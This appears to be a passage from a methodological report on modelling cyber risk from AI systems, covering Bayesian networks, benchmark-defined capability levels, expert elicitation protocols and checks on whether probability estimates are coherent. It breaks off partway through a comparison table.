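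Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as the key risk indicators. They consider red-teaming and uplift studies more comprehensive, but these are expensive, and each applies to a single AI model that soon becomes obsolete. They look for benchmarks that the best systems have not yet mastered, that researchers respect, and whose tasks resemble the attack step and can be ranked by difficulty. Each of about five tasks taken from a benchmark defines a capability level. A system at that level solves the task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time but usually fails at harder ones, so a system that solves a hard task but fails an easier one fits no level.

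In network terms, capability is a parent of most of the other variables. Experts estimate each variable at each capability level, and the modellers interpolate between levels. Exceptions include steps that already succeed more than 85 per cent of the time without AI. Murray and colleagues leave these at their baseline values because AI can do little to raise them.

Each variable depends on only one benchmark, the one with the most relevant tasks. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a 2026 forum discussion of the method, one of the modellers says the method's main limitation is probably that it relies on just two cybersecurity benchmarks. Some experts had objected that the task they were given had little to do with the step they had to estimate. The discussion also raises doubts about whether benchmark scores indicate the potential impact of a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.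 The modellers are working to add more realistic tests, such as attacks on simulated networks.

### Combining steps with gates

Murray and colleagues join the steps of an attack with gates, which are rules for calculating a child node's probability from its parents. With five yes/no parents, an OR gate reduces the number of judgements needed from 32 to five.

The table applies three gates to the blackout example at level 2, where criminals had a 20 per cent chance of breaking in and then a 6 per cent chance of cutting the supply. The figures for the separate parts are invented.

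| Gate | When it applies | Formula for two parts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker must succeed at both | p₁ × p₂ | Reach the control system (30%), then cut the supply (20%): 6% |
| OR | The attacker can try both, and one success is enough | 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) | Break in by tricking an employee (12%) or through a software flaw (9%): 20% |
| CHOICE | The attacker must commit to one | q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂ | The same two routes, with attackers choosing to trick an employee 70% of the time: 11% |

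In the AND gate, p₂ is the probability of the second step given success at the first. In the CHOICE gate, q is the probability that the attacker picks the first route. Murray and colleagues describe CHOICE only in words, but the formula follows from the law of total probability. Their example is a thief who can smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or an insider with a USB drive. Trying one route after starting on the other would risk exposure.

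Picking the wrong gate can matter as much as making a wrong estimate. Replacing an OR gate with a CHOICE gate lowers the expected number of blackouts at level 2 from 0.036 to 0.020 a year.

The OR formula assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently, so it overstates the chance of success if modellers apply it to complete paths that share a later step. Suppose two ways of breaking in each work half the time, and both lead to the same final step, which also works half the time. At least one break-in works 75 per cent of the time, so the attack succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time. Treating the two paths as separate attacks with a 25 per cent chance each gives about 44 per cent, because it allows the attacker a second, independent try at the final step. Murray and colleagues avoid this by calculating shared steps only once.

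Modellers often add a "leak" to an OR gate, a small probability that the attacker gets through by a route that nobody listed. A leak of 3 per cent would raise the chance of a break-in from 20 to 22 per cent. Murray and colleagues set every leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not included all possible paths.

### The Berkeley phishing network

Jackson and colleagues begin with a sample threshold. An AI system crosses it if its capabilities change attackers' methods so much that they outpace cyber defence, or if the capabilities cause a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They concede that this wording has some of the faults they criticise in companies' thresholds. They aim to show how to turn such a statement into measurable variables, and they do so for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages that seem to come from a trusted source.

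On the attackers' side, the variables are how realistic AI-generated messages and websites are, how well AI selects and researches victims, how much of a campaign it automates, and how much the volume of phishing rises. Each becomes a node with a few possible states. The rise in volume has four states, whose probabilities might depend on the availability of AI tools for attackers and on how well current filters detect phishing. Arrows would then run from those two variables to the rise in volume.

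The defensive variables include email filtering, staff training, how quickly a company contains an attack, and the AI developer's own restrictions. Jackson and colleagues suggest evidence for both offensive and defensive variables. For filtering, they propose measuring how much a filter's accuracy drops on messages that AI has tailored to the recipient. Their diagram relates variables such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering" to a single outcome, whether an employee opens a malicious email. Outcomes like this one would help determine the state of a threshold node, such as "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Intolerable".

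Because the defences are separate variables, a company could use the network to estimate how much the risk would fall if filtering improved. SaferAI's method instead includes the target's defences in the scenario, and experts take them into account when they estimate each step.

SaferAI has put numbers on its nine models, while the Berkeley group describes its networks as "toy" and "illustrative". The Berkeley group collected figures that could inform the nodes, but turning them into probabilities is difficult. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, for example, 54 per cent of people clicked on a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, a language model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing emails without any false alarms. Multiplying the share of emails that such a filter misses by the click rate gives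 a success rate of about 1.5 per cent (0.0275 × 0.54). But this assumes that the filter works as well in a company's mailbox as in the experiment, and that the emails it misses are no more convincing than the rest. The experiment also measured clicks, whereas the diagram's outcome is opening an email. Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a standard method for translating evaluation results into probabilities.

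Another drawback of the threshold node is that its "Intolerable" state combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger people should accept. Jackson and colleagues themselves regard that judgement as a question for society. SaferAI's models end in a quantity of harm, so a regulator can change the limit without rebuilding the network.

### How finely to divide an attack

Murray and colleagues see several advantages in small steps. Experts find a narrow question easier than one that requires them to weigh many factors at once. Benchmarks test narrow skills, so small steps are easier to match to them. A detailed model also makes it possible to see which step is the bottleneck, where safeguards or further research would do the most good.

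But dividing a model into small steps can make it less accurate. An expert estimating how often a state's hackers get into a network can draw on knowledge of how often they succeed by any route. Dividing the question means listing the routes, and the list will be incomplete. In the blackout example, a modeller who included only phishing steps in the break-in and forgot about software flaws would get 12 per cent instead of 20. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that the combined figure matches no attack that could really happen.

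Errors in the estimates also compound with each added step. If an attack has twelve steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, and experts estimate 80 per cent for each, their estimate for the whole attack is 7 per cent instead of the correct 28 per cent.

More steps also mean more work for the experts. A model with 15 variables and five capability levels needs 75 estimates from each expert, and Murray and colleagues report that one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. The number of possible relationships between variables grows even faster, from 10 pairs with five variables to 45 with ten, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out. Most current models assume that the variables in each pair are independent.

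Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate each part and the model covers the different ways AI could help. They avoid steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, steps that repeat an obstacle already counted, and steps whose outcome would change the path the attack takes. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

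The workshop participants were more sceptical of detail. They warned that where evidence is sparse, a complicated model can seem more accurate than it is and be too sensitive to weak assumptions, while a simple one may be more stable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the right structure depends on the decision the model informs. Choosing safeguards requires an accurate account of how attacks work, whereas deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold requires a model that is clear near that threshold. Thresholds fixed in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable models.

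A fairly coarse model is preferable for setting a capability threshold, as long as its steps still correspond to something testers can measure. Modellers can build a detailed version alongside it to find bottlenecks. If the coarse model gives a 20 per cent chance of a break-in and the detailed one gives 12 per cent, they should look for a route that the detailed model leaves out.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

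A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, because a modeller multiplying probabilities along the arrows would have no variable to start from. But attack and defence continually influence each other. For example, a new kind of phishing leads companies to improve their filters, which leads criminals to change their messages.

Murray and colleagues use a static network, which describes the whole year with one set of probabilities. They consider this reasonable because the period is short and data are lacking, but it means experts must average over everything that changes during the year. Suppose criminals succeed in 20 per cent of their attempts to break into electricity companies in the first three months after a new AI system is released, and in 12 per cent for the rest of the year because defences have improved. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average is 14 per cent. If half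 of them come in the first three months, it is 16 per cent. Neither average shows that the danger is greatest just after release, when temporary safeguards would help most.

One solution is to give each variable a separate copy for each month. An arrow can then run from this month's defences to next month's attacks without forming a loop, but the model needs many more estimates. For example, an invented network has three yes/no variables: whether criminals use a new method, whether defences are strong, and whether an attack succeeds. A static version in which success depends on the other two needs six probabilities. If next month's method depends on this month's method and defences, and next month's defences depend on this month's defences and on whether an attack succeeded, the network needs eight more, for a total of 14, as long as the same rules apply every month. If the rules change monthly,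 a one-year model needs 138, and repeating it for five capability levels brings the total to 690.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes two alternatives. Modellers can keep the network static and update it often, or simulate individual attackers and defenders responding to each other. The workshop participants feared that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with changing threats.

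### Attacks that the model omits

Adding a scenario to a risk model can only raise the probability that at least one of the scenarios happens. If the estimates for the included scenarios are right, the total is therefore a lower bound on the true risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that many current methods produce such lower bounds, which can still help compare safeguards or identify the main dangers.

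If the modelled attacks alone exceed the limit, the total risk does too, so a lower bound on the risk can justify restrictions. But if the modelled attacks stay below the limit, the total may still exceed it, so a capability threshold derived from an incomplete model may be too high. In the blackout example, if the 1 per cent limit covers all cyberattacks on the electricity supply, counting omitted attacks that add 0.003 successes a year is enough to lower the threshold from level 2 to level 1.

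Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth to make each scenario detailed enough to estimate. They expect entirely new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading program against driverless cars, to make up a fairly small part of the risk over 12 months. But attack methods can change a lot in that time. In early 2025, according to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. By November, investigators had found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Scenarios based on earlier incidents might not have included either kind of attack.

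Murray and colleagues may also underestimate the damage from the attacks they do include. Their experts give ranges for the average damage, and these ranges do not capture how much individual attacks differ. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the harm, the method will probably understate the total, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately.

A systematic search can reduce omissions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that works through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect, instead of starting from known attacks. Murray and colleagues think the resulting choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. Modellers could also allow for unknown attacks with a leak or by reserving part of the limit, but they would have to guess how much to allow. Comparing independently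 built models helps to expose attacks that only some of them include, but not attacks that they all miss.

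## Asking experts for conditional probabilities

Once modellers have chosen the variables and arrows, they need probabilities for every table in the network. Where data are scarce, they get these through elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and their uncertainty from experts. The tables soon become too large to fill in by hand. If every variable is yes/no, a child with five parents needs 32 probabilities, and if every variable has three states, a child with three parents needs 81 and a child with four needs 243 (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025, *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*). *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013, first published in 1999) describes a Dutch network for choosing cancer treatments that needed almost 3,000. Modellers can reduce the burden by asking for fewer numbers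 or by making each question easier to answer.

### Filling a table from a few answers

The most studied shortcut, noisy-OR, extends the OR gate to causes that may be present or absent. Each cause has a strength, which is the probability that it produces the effect by itself. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, and so does the leak, which stands for unlisted causes:

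P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − strength₁) × (1 − strength₂) × …

Suppose that intruders can get into a company's network because staff reuse passwords (strength 0.3) or because a server lacks a security update (strength 0.2), and that the leak, the probability of a break-in when neither weakness is present, is 0.05. If both weaknesses are present, the probability of a break-in is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.468. It is 0.335 with only the reused passwords and 0.24 with only the outdated server. For an event with five parents, an expert gives six numbers (five strengths and the leak) instead of 32 conditional probabilities.

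The modeller has to word the questions carefully. If the modeller asks how often intruders succeed when reused passwords are the only listed weakness, the right answer is 0.335, which includes the leak, the chance that intruders succeed by an unlisted route. A modeller who enters 0.335 and 0.24 as the strengths counts the leak three times and gets 0.52 instead of 0.468.

Noisy-OR assumes that causes neither strengthen nor weaken each other's effects. But a stolen password might be of little use on an updated server and give full control of an outdated one. If an expert thinks that a stolen password and an outdated server together give intruders an 80 per cent chance of success, noisy-OR cannot match both that answer and the expert's answers for each weakness alone. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, whose method has been used to build networks for defence problems,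 notes that parents in such networks seldom act independently and often have more than two states. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which noisy-MAX, a version of noisy-OR for variables with several ordered states, fitted up to half of the probability tables well in two of the three networks examined.

Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and a colleague developed ranked nodes for variables with ordered states such as low, medium and high. Experts give each parent variable a weight, and the child variable's distribution is centred on the weighted average of its parents. Suppose a company's security depends on staff training (weight 2) and email filtering (weight 1). On a scale from 0 to 1, the midpoints of the three states are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If training is high and filtering is low, the average is (2 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6) / 3 = 0.61. The method draws a bell curve around 0.61, cuts it off at 0 and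 1, and divides the area among the three states. With a standard deviation of 0.15, security is low with probability 3 per cent, medium with 62 per cent and high with 35 per cent. Experts usually have to find the weights and the width of the curve by trial and error.

Other methods have experts fill in some rows of the table and interpolate the rest. For Cain's calculator, experts supply the best case, the worst case, and each case that differs from the best in a single parent. Suppose that defences stop an intruder 90 per cent of the time in the best case and 10 per cent in the worst, a gap of 80 points. Poor training alone lowers the figure to 70 per cent, which keeps three-quarters of the gap. Poor monitoring alone lowers it to 50 per cent, which keeps half. If both are poor, the calculator multiplies these fractions to keep 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 per cent of the gap, and estimates that defences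 succeed 10 + 0.375 × 80 = 40 per cent of the time.

InterBeta needs only the best and worst rows, though it works better if experts also say how important each parent is. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, to each of the two rows. Every other row gets a mixture:

α = w × α(best) + (1 − w) × α(worst)

The same formula applies to β. The weight w runs from 0 for the worst row to 1 for the best. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) gives an example about household food security, where the best row has α = 0.6 and β = 1.2 and the worst has α = 1.6 and β = 0.9. A household with poor access to shops (0), good food availability (1) and a moderate income (0.5) has w = 0.5 if the three parents matter equally. This gives α = 1.1 and β = 1.05, a nearly flat curve, so each of the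 four levels of food security has a probability of about a quarter.

The table compares the methods for a yes/no child with five yes/no parents.

| Method | Answers needed | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 32 | None about how parents combine | Experts tire and start to rush |
| Noisy-OR with leak | 6 | Causes act independently | Two causes together do far more than either alone |
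| Ranked nodes | 6 | The child follows a weighted average, with the same spread in every row | States have no natural order, or one bad parent outweighs all the others |
| Cain's calculator | 7 | Each parent removes the same share of the gap, whatever the others are | One combination is a special case |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 7 | Every row lies between the best and the worst | One parent reverses the effect of another |

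Barons and colleagues tested InterBeta on tables that experts had already completed. Ten experts had estimated the abundance of honey bees under eight combinations of weather, disease control and environment. Five others had estimated food security in the Australian state of Victoria under 12 combinations of income, food availability and access. Given only the best and worst rows, InterBeta smoothed out the cases in between. For one of these, an expert had put the probability of high food security at 20 per cent, but InterBeta gave 60 per cent. Adding a weight for each parent brought InterBeta's tables much closer to the experts'. Adding a separate weight for each state of each parent improved them only slightly more.

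Blomaard and colleagues compared several methods, including InterBeta and ranked nodes, on 34 conditional probability tables. For the largest table, about sea ice and polar bears, InterBeta with parent weights needed 11 numbers, 96 per cent fewer than the full table. Its most likely state matched the experts' in 76 per cent of rows. Ranked nodes needed 16 numbers and matched the experts in 57 per cent of rows.

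In both studies, a computer chose the weights that best reproduced the completed tables. Experts who have to state the weights themselves will probably do worse. The studies also measured only agreement with experts, and the experts may be wrong. Blomaard and colleagues suggest that a shortcut could be more accurate than a full table if it tires experts less, but they did not test this.

The greatest danger of using a shortcut to set a capability threshold is that it will hide a sudden rise in risk. An AI system that can both find software flaws and write working exploits may be far more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. A method that assumes no such interaction will underestimate the risk and may put the threshold too high. Modellers should therefore ask experts directly about combinations where they suspect a jump, and use a shortcut for the rest. Generating a whole table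 and asking experts to correct it is less safe. Barons and colleagues describe a tool that works this way, and its users changed little, mostly because they were short of time or unsure of the answers.

### Words and comparisons instead of numbers

Experts are often more confident about which of two events is more likely than about the probability of either. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel and van der Gaag, 2013; first published in 1995) proposes a way to combine such comparisons with numerical estimates. The method turns each statement from an expert into an equation or inequality about the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every complete combination of states. A computer then generates random joint distributions and keeps those that satisfy every statement. These show which values remain plausible for the probabilities that nobody has estimated.

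Their example has four yes/no variables related to HIV infection, which have 16 possible combinations. One statement is that sexual intercourse is more common than needle sharing, and another is that needle sharing causes between 10 and 25 per cent of infections. They used 10,000 distributions that satisfied the statements to work out the range of values, and how likely each value was, for probabilities that the statements didn't mention.

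In the blackout example, an expert might estimate that criminals break into the electricity company's network 12 per cent of the time at capability level 1 and 35 per cent at level 3, but be unsure about level 2. If more capability never makes a break-in less likely, the level 2 figure lies between 12 and 35 per cent. If the expert adds that the rise from level 2 to level 3 is larger than the rise from level 1 to level 2, the figure must be below 23.5 per cent. Treating all the remaining values as equally likely gives an average of about 18 per cent.

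That last step is an assumption, and Druzdzel and van der Gaag make the same one about joint distributions. Their method becomes slow in large networks, because each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations. It can also check an expert's answers, because the statements are inconsistent if no distribution satisfies all of them.

Van der Gaag and colleagues used words to speed up the questioning. Two cancer specialists had struggled with mathematical notation and with imagining 100 patients who shared a rare set of characteristics, so the researchers instead described each case in a short text beside a scale marked with both numbers and words. "Probable" was near 85 per cent, for example, and "improbable" near 15. With this scale, the specialists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour.

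The specialists nevertheless read "improbable" as 5 per cent or less, because oncologists rarely tell a patient that something is impossible. The difference was noticeable because the scale had numbers. If a company describes a risk only as "very unlikely", its readers can't check whether they interpret the phrase as the company does.

### Asking about an AI system that may not exist yet

An expert can't estimate the effect of "high capability" without knowing what it means. Murray and colleagues therefore use the five or so benchmark tasks that define their capability levels. They space these evenly through the difficulty ranking, sometimes swapping one for a nearby task that tests a different skill. For each task, they ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve and that the attackers have full access to the system. They might then ask how likely a criminal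 group would be to succeed in developing a particular kind of malware.

The modellers give the experts the evidence behind the baseline estimates and ask them to consider what else a system capable of solving the task could do, and which defences would still work against it. When estimating damage, the experts might consider whether AI would lead to larger ransoms.

Interpolating between the answers gives a curve. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and the hardest task solved is number 10 at level 1, 20 at level 2, 30 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. In the blackout example, criminals break in 20 per cent of the time at level 2 and 35 per cent at level 3. A system that solves everything up to task 25 is halfway between those levels, so a straight line gives 27.5 per cent. The same method gives 3.5 attempts a year and a 9 per cent chance of cutting the supply after a break-in. Multiplying all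 three gives 0.087 successful attacks a year. Drawing a straight line between the final rates at levels 2 and 3 instead would give 0.102.

The result depends more on such choices when the levels are further apart. Evenly spaced tasks give a good overview of the risk, but they are not ideal for finding a threshold. In the example, the risk exceeds a limit of 1 per cent a year somewhere between tasks 10 and 20, so a question about task 15 would be more useful than one about task 35. Modellers can only extrapolate the curve beyond the hardest task, so it has no firm basis there.

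A more serious problem is that experts may have different systems in mind when they answer the same question. One may picture a system that is good at hacking exercises but loses track of long operations, while another pictures a system that solves the same exercises and can also run an entire attack unaided. If the first expert answers 15 per cent and the second 45, their average of 30 per cent applies to neither system, even though they might agree completely about how attackers would use each one.

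Splitting the question helps experts see whether they disagree about AI or about attacks. They first estimate the probability that a system able to solve the task could also run a long operation, and then the probability of a successful attack with and without that ability. If the first estimate is 60 per cent, and the other two are 45 per cent with the ability and 15 per cent without it, the law of total probability gives an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 33 per cent.

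Experts may also assume different dates. If no existing system can solve a task, one expert may assume the question is about a time several years away, when defenders will have better AI too. Another may imagine the system being released tomorrow. The question should therefore specify the year, the state of the defences, whether the system refuses harmful requests, and how much it costs to use.

### IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method

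Elicitation protocols are meant to stop experts from following the most confident person in the group. Murray and colleagues and Barons and colleagues both use IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the questions and answers them privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion about the evidence and different readings of the questions. The experts revise their answers privately, and the analyst averages the revised answers.

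Under IDEA, experts usually give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. Considering the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence. Because experts choose different levels of confidence, the analyst often rescales the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent, a best guess of 20, and 70 per cent confidence. To turn this into a 90 per cent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70. The new range is about 7 to 46 per cent.

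SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgements and then a discussion, but the group finishes by agreeing on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal view. By the end, the group has examined the reasons for the distribution together. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and agreeing on every distribution takes too long for a table with dozens of entries.

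The statistician Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, experts typically give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions the true value should fall below their 5th percentile about once, between the 5th and 50th about nine times, between the 50th and 95th about nine times, and above the 95th about once.

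Suppose expert A matches this pattern exactly and expert B's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. B's 90 per cent ranges then contain the truth only 12 times out of 20. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It is 1 for A and about 0.006 for B. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if B's ranges are twice as informative as A's, B gets only about 1 per cent of the total weight.

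The choice of weights can change a capability threshold. Suppose expert A estimates 0.005 successful attacks a year at level 1 of the blackout example and expert B estimates 0.020. Equal weights give 0.0125, which is more than the 0.01005 that a 1 per cent limit allows, so the threshold falls from level 2 to level 1. With Cooke's weights, the estimate is about 0.005 and the threshold stays at level 2. The result can also depend on whether the analyst averages the experts' estimates before or after multiplying the steps.

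### How far to trust the answers, and what they cost

In the bee study, a calibration exercise found no significant differences among the ten experts, so the researchers weighted them equally. In the food study, InterBeta reproduced the group's table about equally well with equal weights and with performance weights. Barons and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a shortcut may not need calibration questions. But they tested only how well the shortcut matched the experts' answers, and those answers could be inaccurate. Even if every expert gets the same weight, calibration questions can show that the whole group is overconfident.

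Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises and forecasting tips, but weight their estimates equally. Better evidence of calibration would be hard to get. The analyst can score estimates about past cyberattacks, but not estimates about an AI system that nobody has built, and an expert who is good at the first may be bad at the second. Jackson and colleagues report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that groups of human experts have disagreed about cyber risks from AI, so even human estimates are an uncertain standard for judging other methods.

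Suitable experts are also scarce, since they need to understand both AI and the danger in question. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that skilled general forecasters might match specialists on some questions, but doubted they would on very technical ones. Murray and colleagues use such forecasters to question the specialists' reasoning during the discussion. Some researchers are also testing language models prompted to answer as specialists.

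The bee study took two days to elicit 16 probabilities, and the researchers had to simplify their variables to finish in time. The food study elicited 48 in two days. The cancer specialists gave about 1,000 in two months, in two-hour interviews every two weeks, but each interview took the researchers about ten hours to prepare. SaferAI's models can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. A 15-variable model needs 75 estimates, each consisting of four numbers and given in two rounds, for a total of 600 numbers. To make this manageable, Murray and colleagues let the experts work in their own time.

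The effort of eliciting estimates also limits what the models can include. Murray and colleagues condition each step on a single benchmark, partly because two benchmarks with five levels each would require 25 estimates per step instead of five. InterBeta could reduce the 25 to about ten: the best and worst cases, plus four weights for each benchmark. But it would assume that the abilities measured by the two benchmarks do not reinforce each other.

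Modellers can also ask for precision only where it most affects the results. Van der Gaag and colleagues told the cancer specialists that rough answers would do at first. The researchers planned to calculate which answers most affected the network's results and refine only those. In the blackout example, the experts could give quick estimates for levels 3 and 4, which are far above the limit, and spend most of their time on levels 1 and 2.

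## Finding and repairing inconsistent answers

Experts who estimate the same risk in several ways often contradict themselves. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an AI model has a dangerous capability. The expert puts the chance of harm within a year at 10 per cent if the model has the capability and 2 per cent if it does not. Asked separately, the expert puts the overall chance of harm at 3 per cent. But by the law of total probability, the first three answers imply 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 5.2 per cent. If the risk threshold is 4 per cent, whether the model passes depends on which of the two overall estimates is used.

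A set of probabilities is coherent if a single joint distribution could produce all of them. In this example, the first three answers determine the whole distribution: 4 per cent for capability with harm, 36 per cent for capability without harm, 1.2 per cent for harm without capability, and 58.8 per cent for neither. The total probability of harm is then 5.2 per cent, so no distribution fits all four answers.

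### The betting argument for coherence

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued for coherence by treating probabilities as prices. Someone who gives an event a 3 per cent chance should be willing to buy or sell, for $3, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A conditional probability is the price of a ticket that is refunded in full if the condition is false. An opponent can choose a set of trades that loses the person money whatever happens if and only if the prices are incoherent.

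The expert in the example should accept these four trades:

- sell a ticket for $3 that pays $100 if there is harm
- buy a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if there is harm, with a refund if the model lacks the capability
- buy a ticket for $2 that pays $100 if there is harm, with a refund if the model has the capability
- buy a ticket for $3.20 that pays $8 if the model has the capability

The table gives the expert's gain or loss on each trade.

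| What happens | $3 ticket sold | $10 ticket | $2 ticket | $3.20 ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, harm | −$97 | +$90 | 0 | +$4.80 | −$2.20 |
| Capability, no harm | +$3 | −$10 | 0 | +$4.80 | −$2.20 |
| No capability, harm | −$97 | 0 | +$98 | −$3.20 | −$2.20 |
| No capability, no harm | +$3 | 0 | −$2 | −$3.20 | −$2.20 |

The $2.20 loss on a $100 ticket matches the 2.2 percentage point gap between 3 and 5.2 per cent. A cautious expert could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, or by selling only at higher prices and buying only at lower ones, but the four original prices still cannot all be fair.

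### Asking more questions than the network needs

A fully specified Bayesian network is always coherent, because multiplying along the arrows gives a joint distribution whenever the numbers in the tables are between 0 and 1 and each row adds up to 1. No choice of the seven numbers in the power-cut network could therefore conflict, and even an expert who filled in the tables carelessly would produce a coherent network. The conflict in the example appeared only because the expert also answered a question that the modeller could have answered by calculation.

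Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe asking only the minimum number of questions, so that incoherence never surfaces, as naive but "by no means rare". Brown had faced conflicting estimates while helping the US Federal Energy Administration estimate energy demand. An analyst could estimate the demand for lighting in schools in the Northwest by multiplying the number of students by bulbs per student, hours of use and wattage, or by adjusting a 1968 figure for later changes. A single estimate could be made in up to a dozen such ways, and the results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more. Officials had often presented the estimate they thought best and suppressed the others.

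Modellers therefore have to plan redundant questions before the elicitation starts. The most useful are about the quantities that decide the threshold. In a model with 15 variables and five capability levels, asking for the overall chance of a successful attack at each level adds only five questions to the existing 75. Experts should answer these before they see the calculated result, and preferably on a different day from the other questions, because an expert who remembers the earlier answers can calculate the overall chance from them.

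Redundant questions can also make the final estimate more precise. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) calculate how much in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*. Suppose an expert estimates a probability directly, then estimates it again assuming some condition is true and once more assuming it is false, where the condition has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the errors in the three answers are independent, combining them triples the precision (the inverse of the variance). If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, precision rises by half. Correlated errors are likely, since experts tend to think about the same factors each time.

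### Checks for a set of answers

The table lists the main checks, with invented answers that fail them.

| Check | Condition | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + P(not C) × P(H given not C) | The worked example: 3% stated, 5.2% implied |
| Product rule in both directions | P(C) × P(H given C) = P(H) × P(C given H) | 40% × 10% = 4%, but 5% × 50% = 2.5% |
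| Bounds on joint events | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Break-in 20%, power cut 5%, both 8% |
| Steady change with capability | R(c) never falls as c rises | 4% at level 2, 3% at level 3 |
| Nested harms | P(damage above $1 billion) ≤ P(damage above $100 million) | 2% and 1% |
| Nested periods | P(within one year) ≤ P(within five years) ≤ the sum of the five yearly probabilities | 3% within one year, 2% within five |

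The worked example also fails the check on joint events. The probability of capability and harm together is 0.40 × 0.10 = 4 per cent, which is more than the expert's 3 per cent for harm overall. The product rule would then give a probability of 0.04/0.03, or 133 per cent, that the model had the capability, given harm.

The laws of probability don't require risk estimates to move in one direction as capability increases, so modellers should impose that pattern only where there is a theoretical reason to. If a question keeps the defences fixed and gives attackers full access to the system, extra capability should not make an attack less likely to succeed. But the risk may actually fall if defenders can use the system too, and forcing the estimates to rise would then discard information.

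Rounding can cause small conflicts, but rounding to the nearest whole per cent cannot explain the gap in the worked example. The unrounded answers would still imply an overall risk of at least 4.6 per cent, while the expert's direct estimate would be at most 3.5 per cent. But experts usually give ranges as well as best guesses. If this expert's ranges were 6 to 15 per cent for harm with the capability and 1 to 3 per cent without it, they would imply an overall risk of 3 to 7.8 per cent. A direct range of 2 to 5 per cent would overlap with this, so only the best guesses would conflict. For longer lists of answers, linear programming can search for a joint distribution that fits them all. If there is none, the same method finds a losing set of bets.

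### Repairing the answers by calculation

The laws of probability require the expert to change something, but not any answer in particular. Lindley and colleagues treat the answers as measurements that contain errors. Their simplest method is least squares, which chooses the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose P(C) stays fixed at 40 per cent, perhaps because it comes from separate tests of the model. The overall probability of harm then rises by:

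(5.2 − 3) / (1 + 0.4² + 0.6²) = 1.45 percentage points

The repair raises the overall probability of harm by 1.45 points, from 3 to 4.4 per cent. Each conditional probability falls by 1.45 points times the probability of its condition, so the probability of harm with the capability falls by 0.58 points to 9.4 per cent, and the probability of harm without it falls by 0.87 points to 1.1 per cent.

Squared distance works badly for small probabilities because it treats a change from 2 to 1 per cent the same as a change from 51 to 50 per cent. In the example, the repair nearly halves the risk without the capability but lowers the risk with it by only 6 per cent. The capability therefore multiplies the risk by eight in the repaired answers, compared with five in the expert's original answers. The method can even produce a negative probability. If the expert had put the risk of harm without the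 capability at 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the repaired value would be about −0.1 per cent.

Another option is to measure the changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For small probabilities, equal changes in log-odds are almost equal proportional changes in p. Lindley and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume constant error size on this scale, because people's absolute errors are smaller near 0 and 1 than near one half. The table compares the two repairs.

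| | Harm with capability | Harm without capability | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answers | 10% | 2% | 3% |
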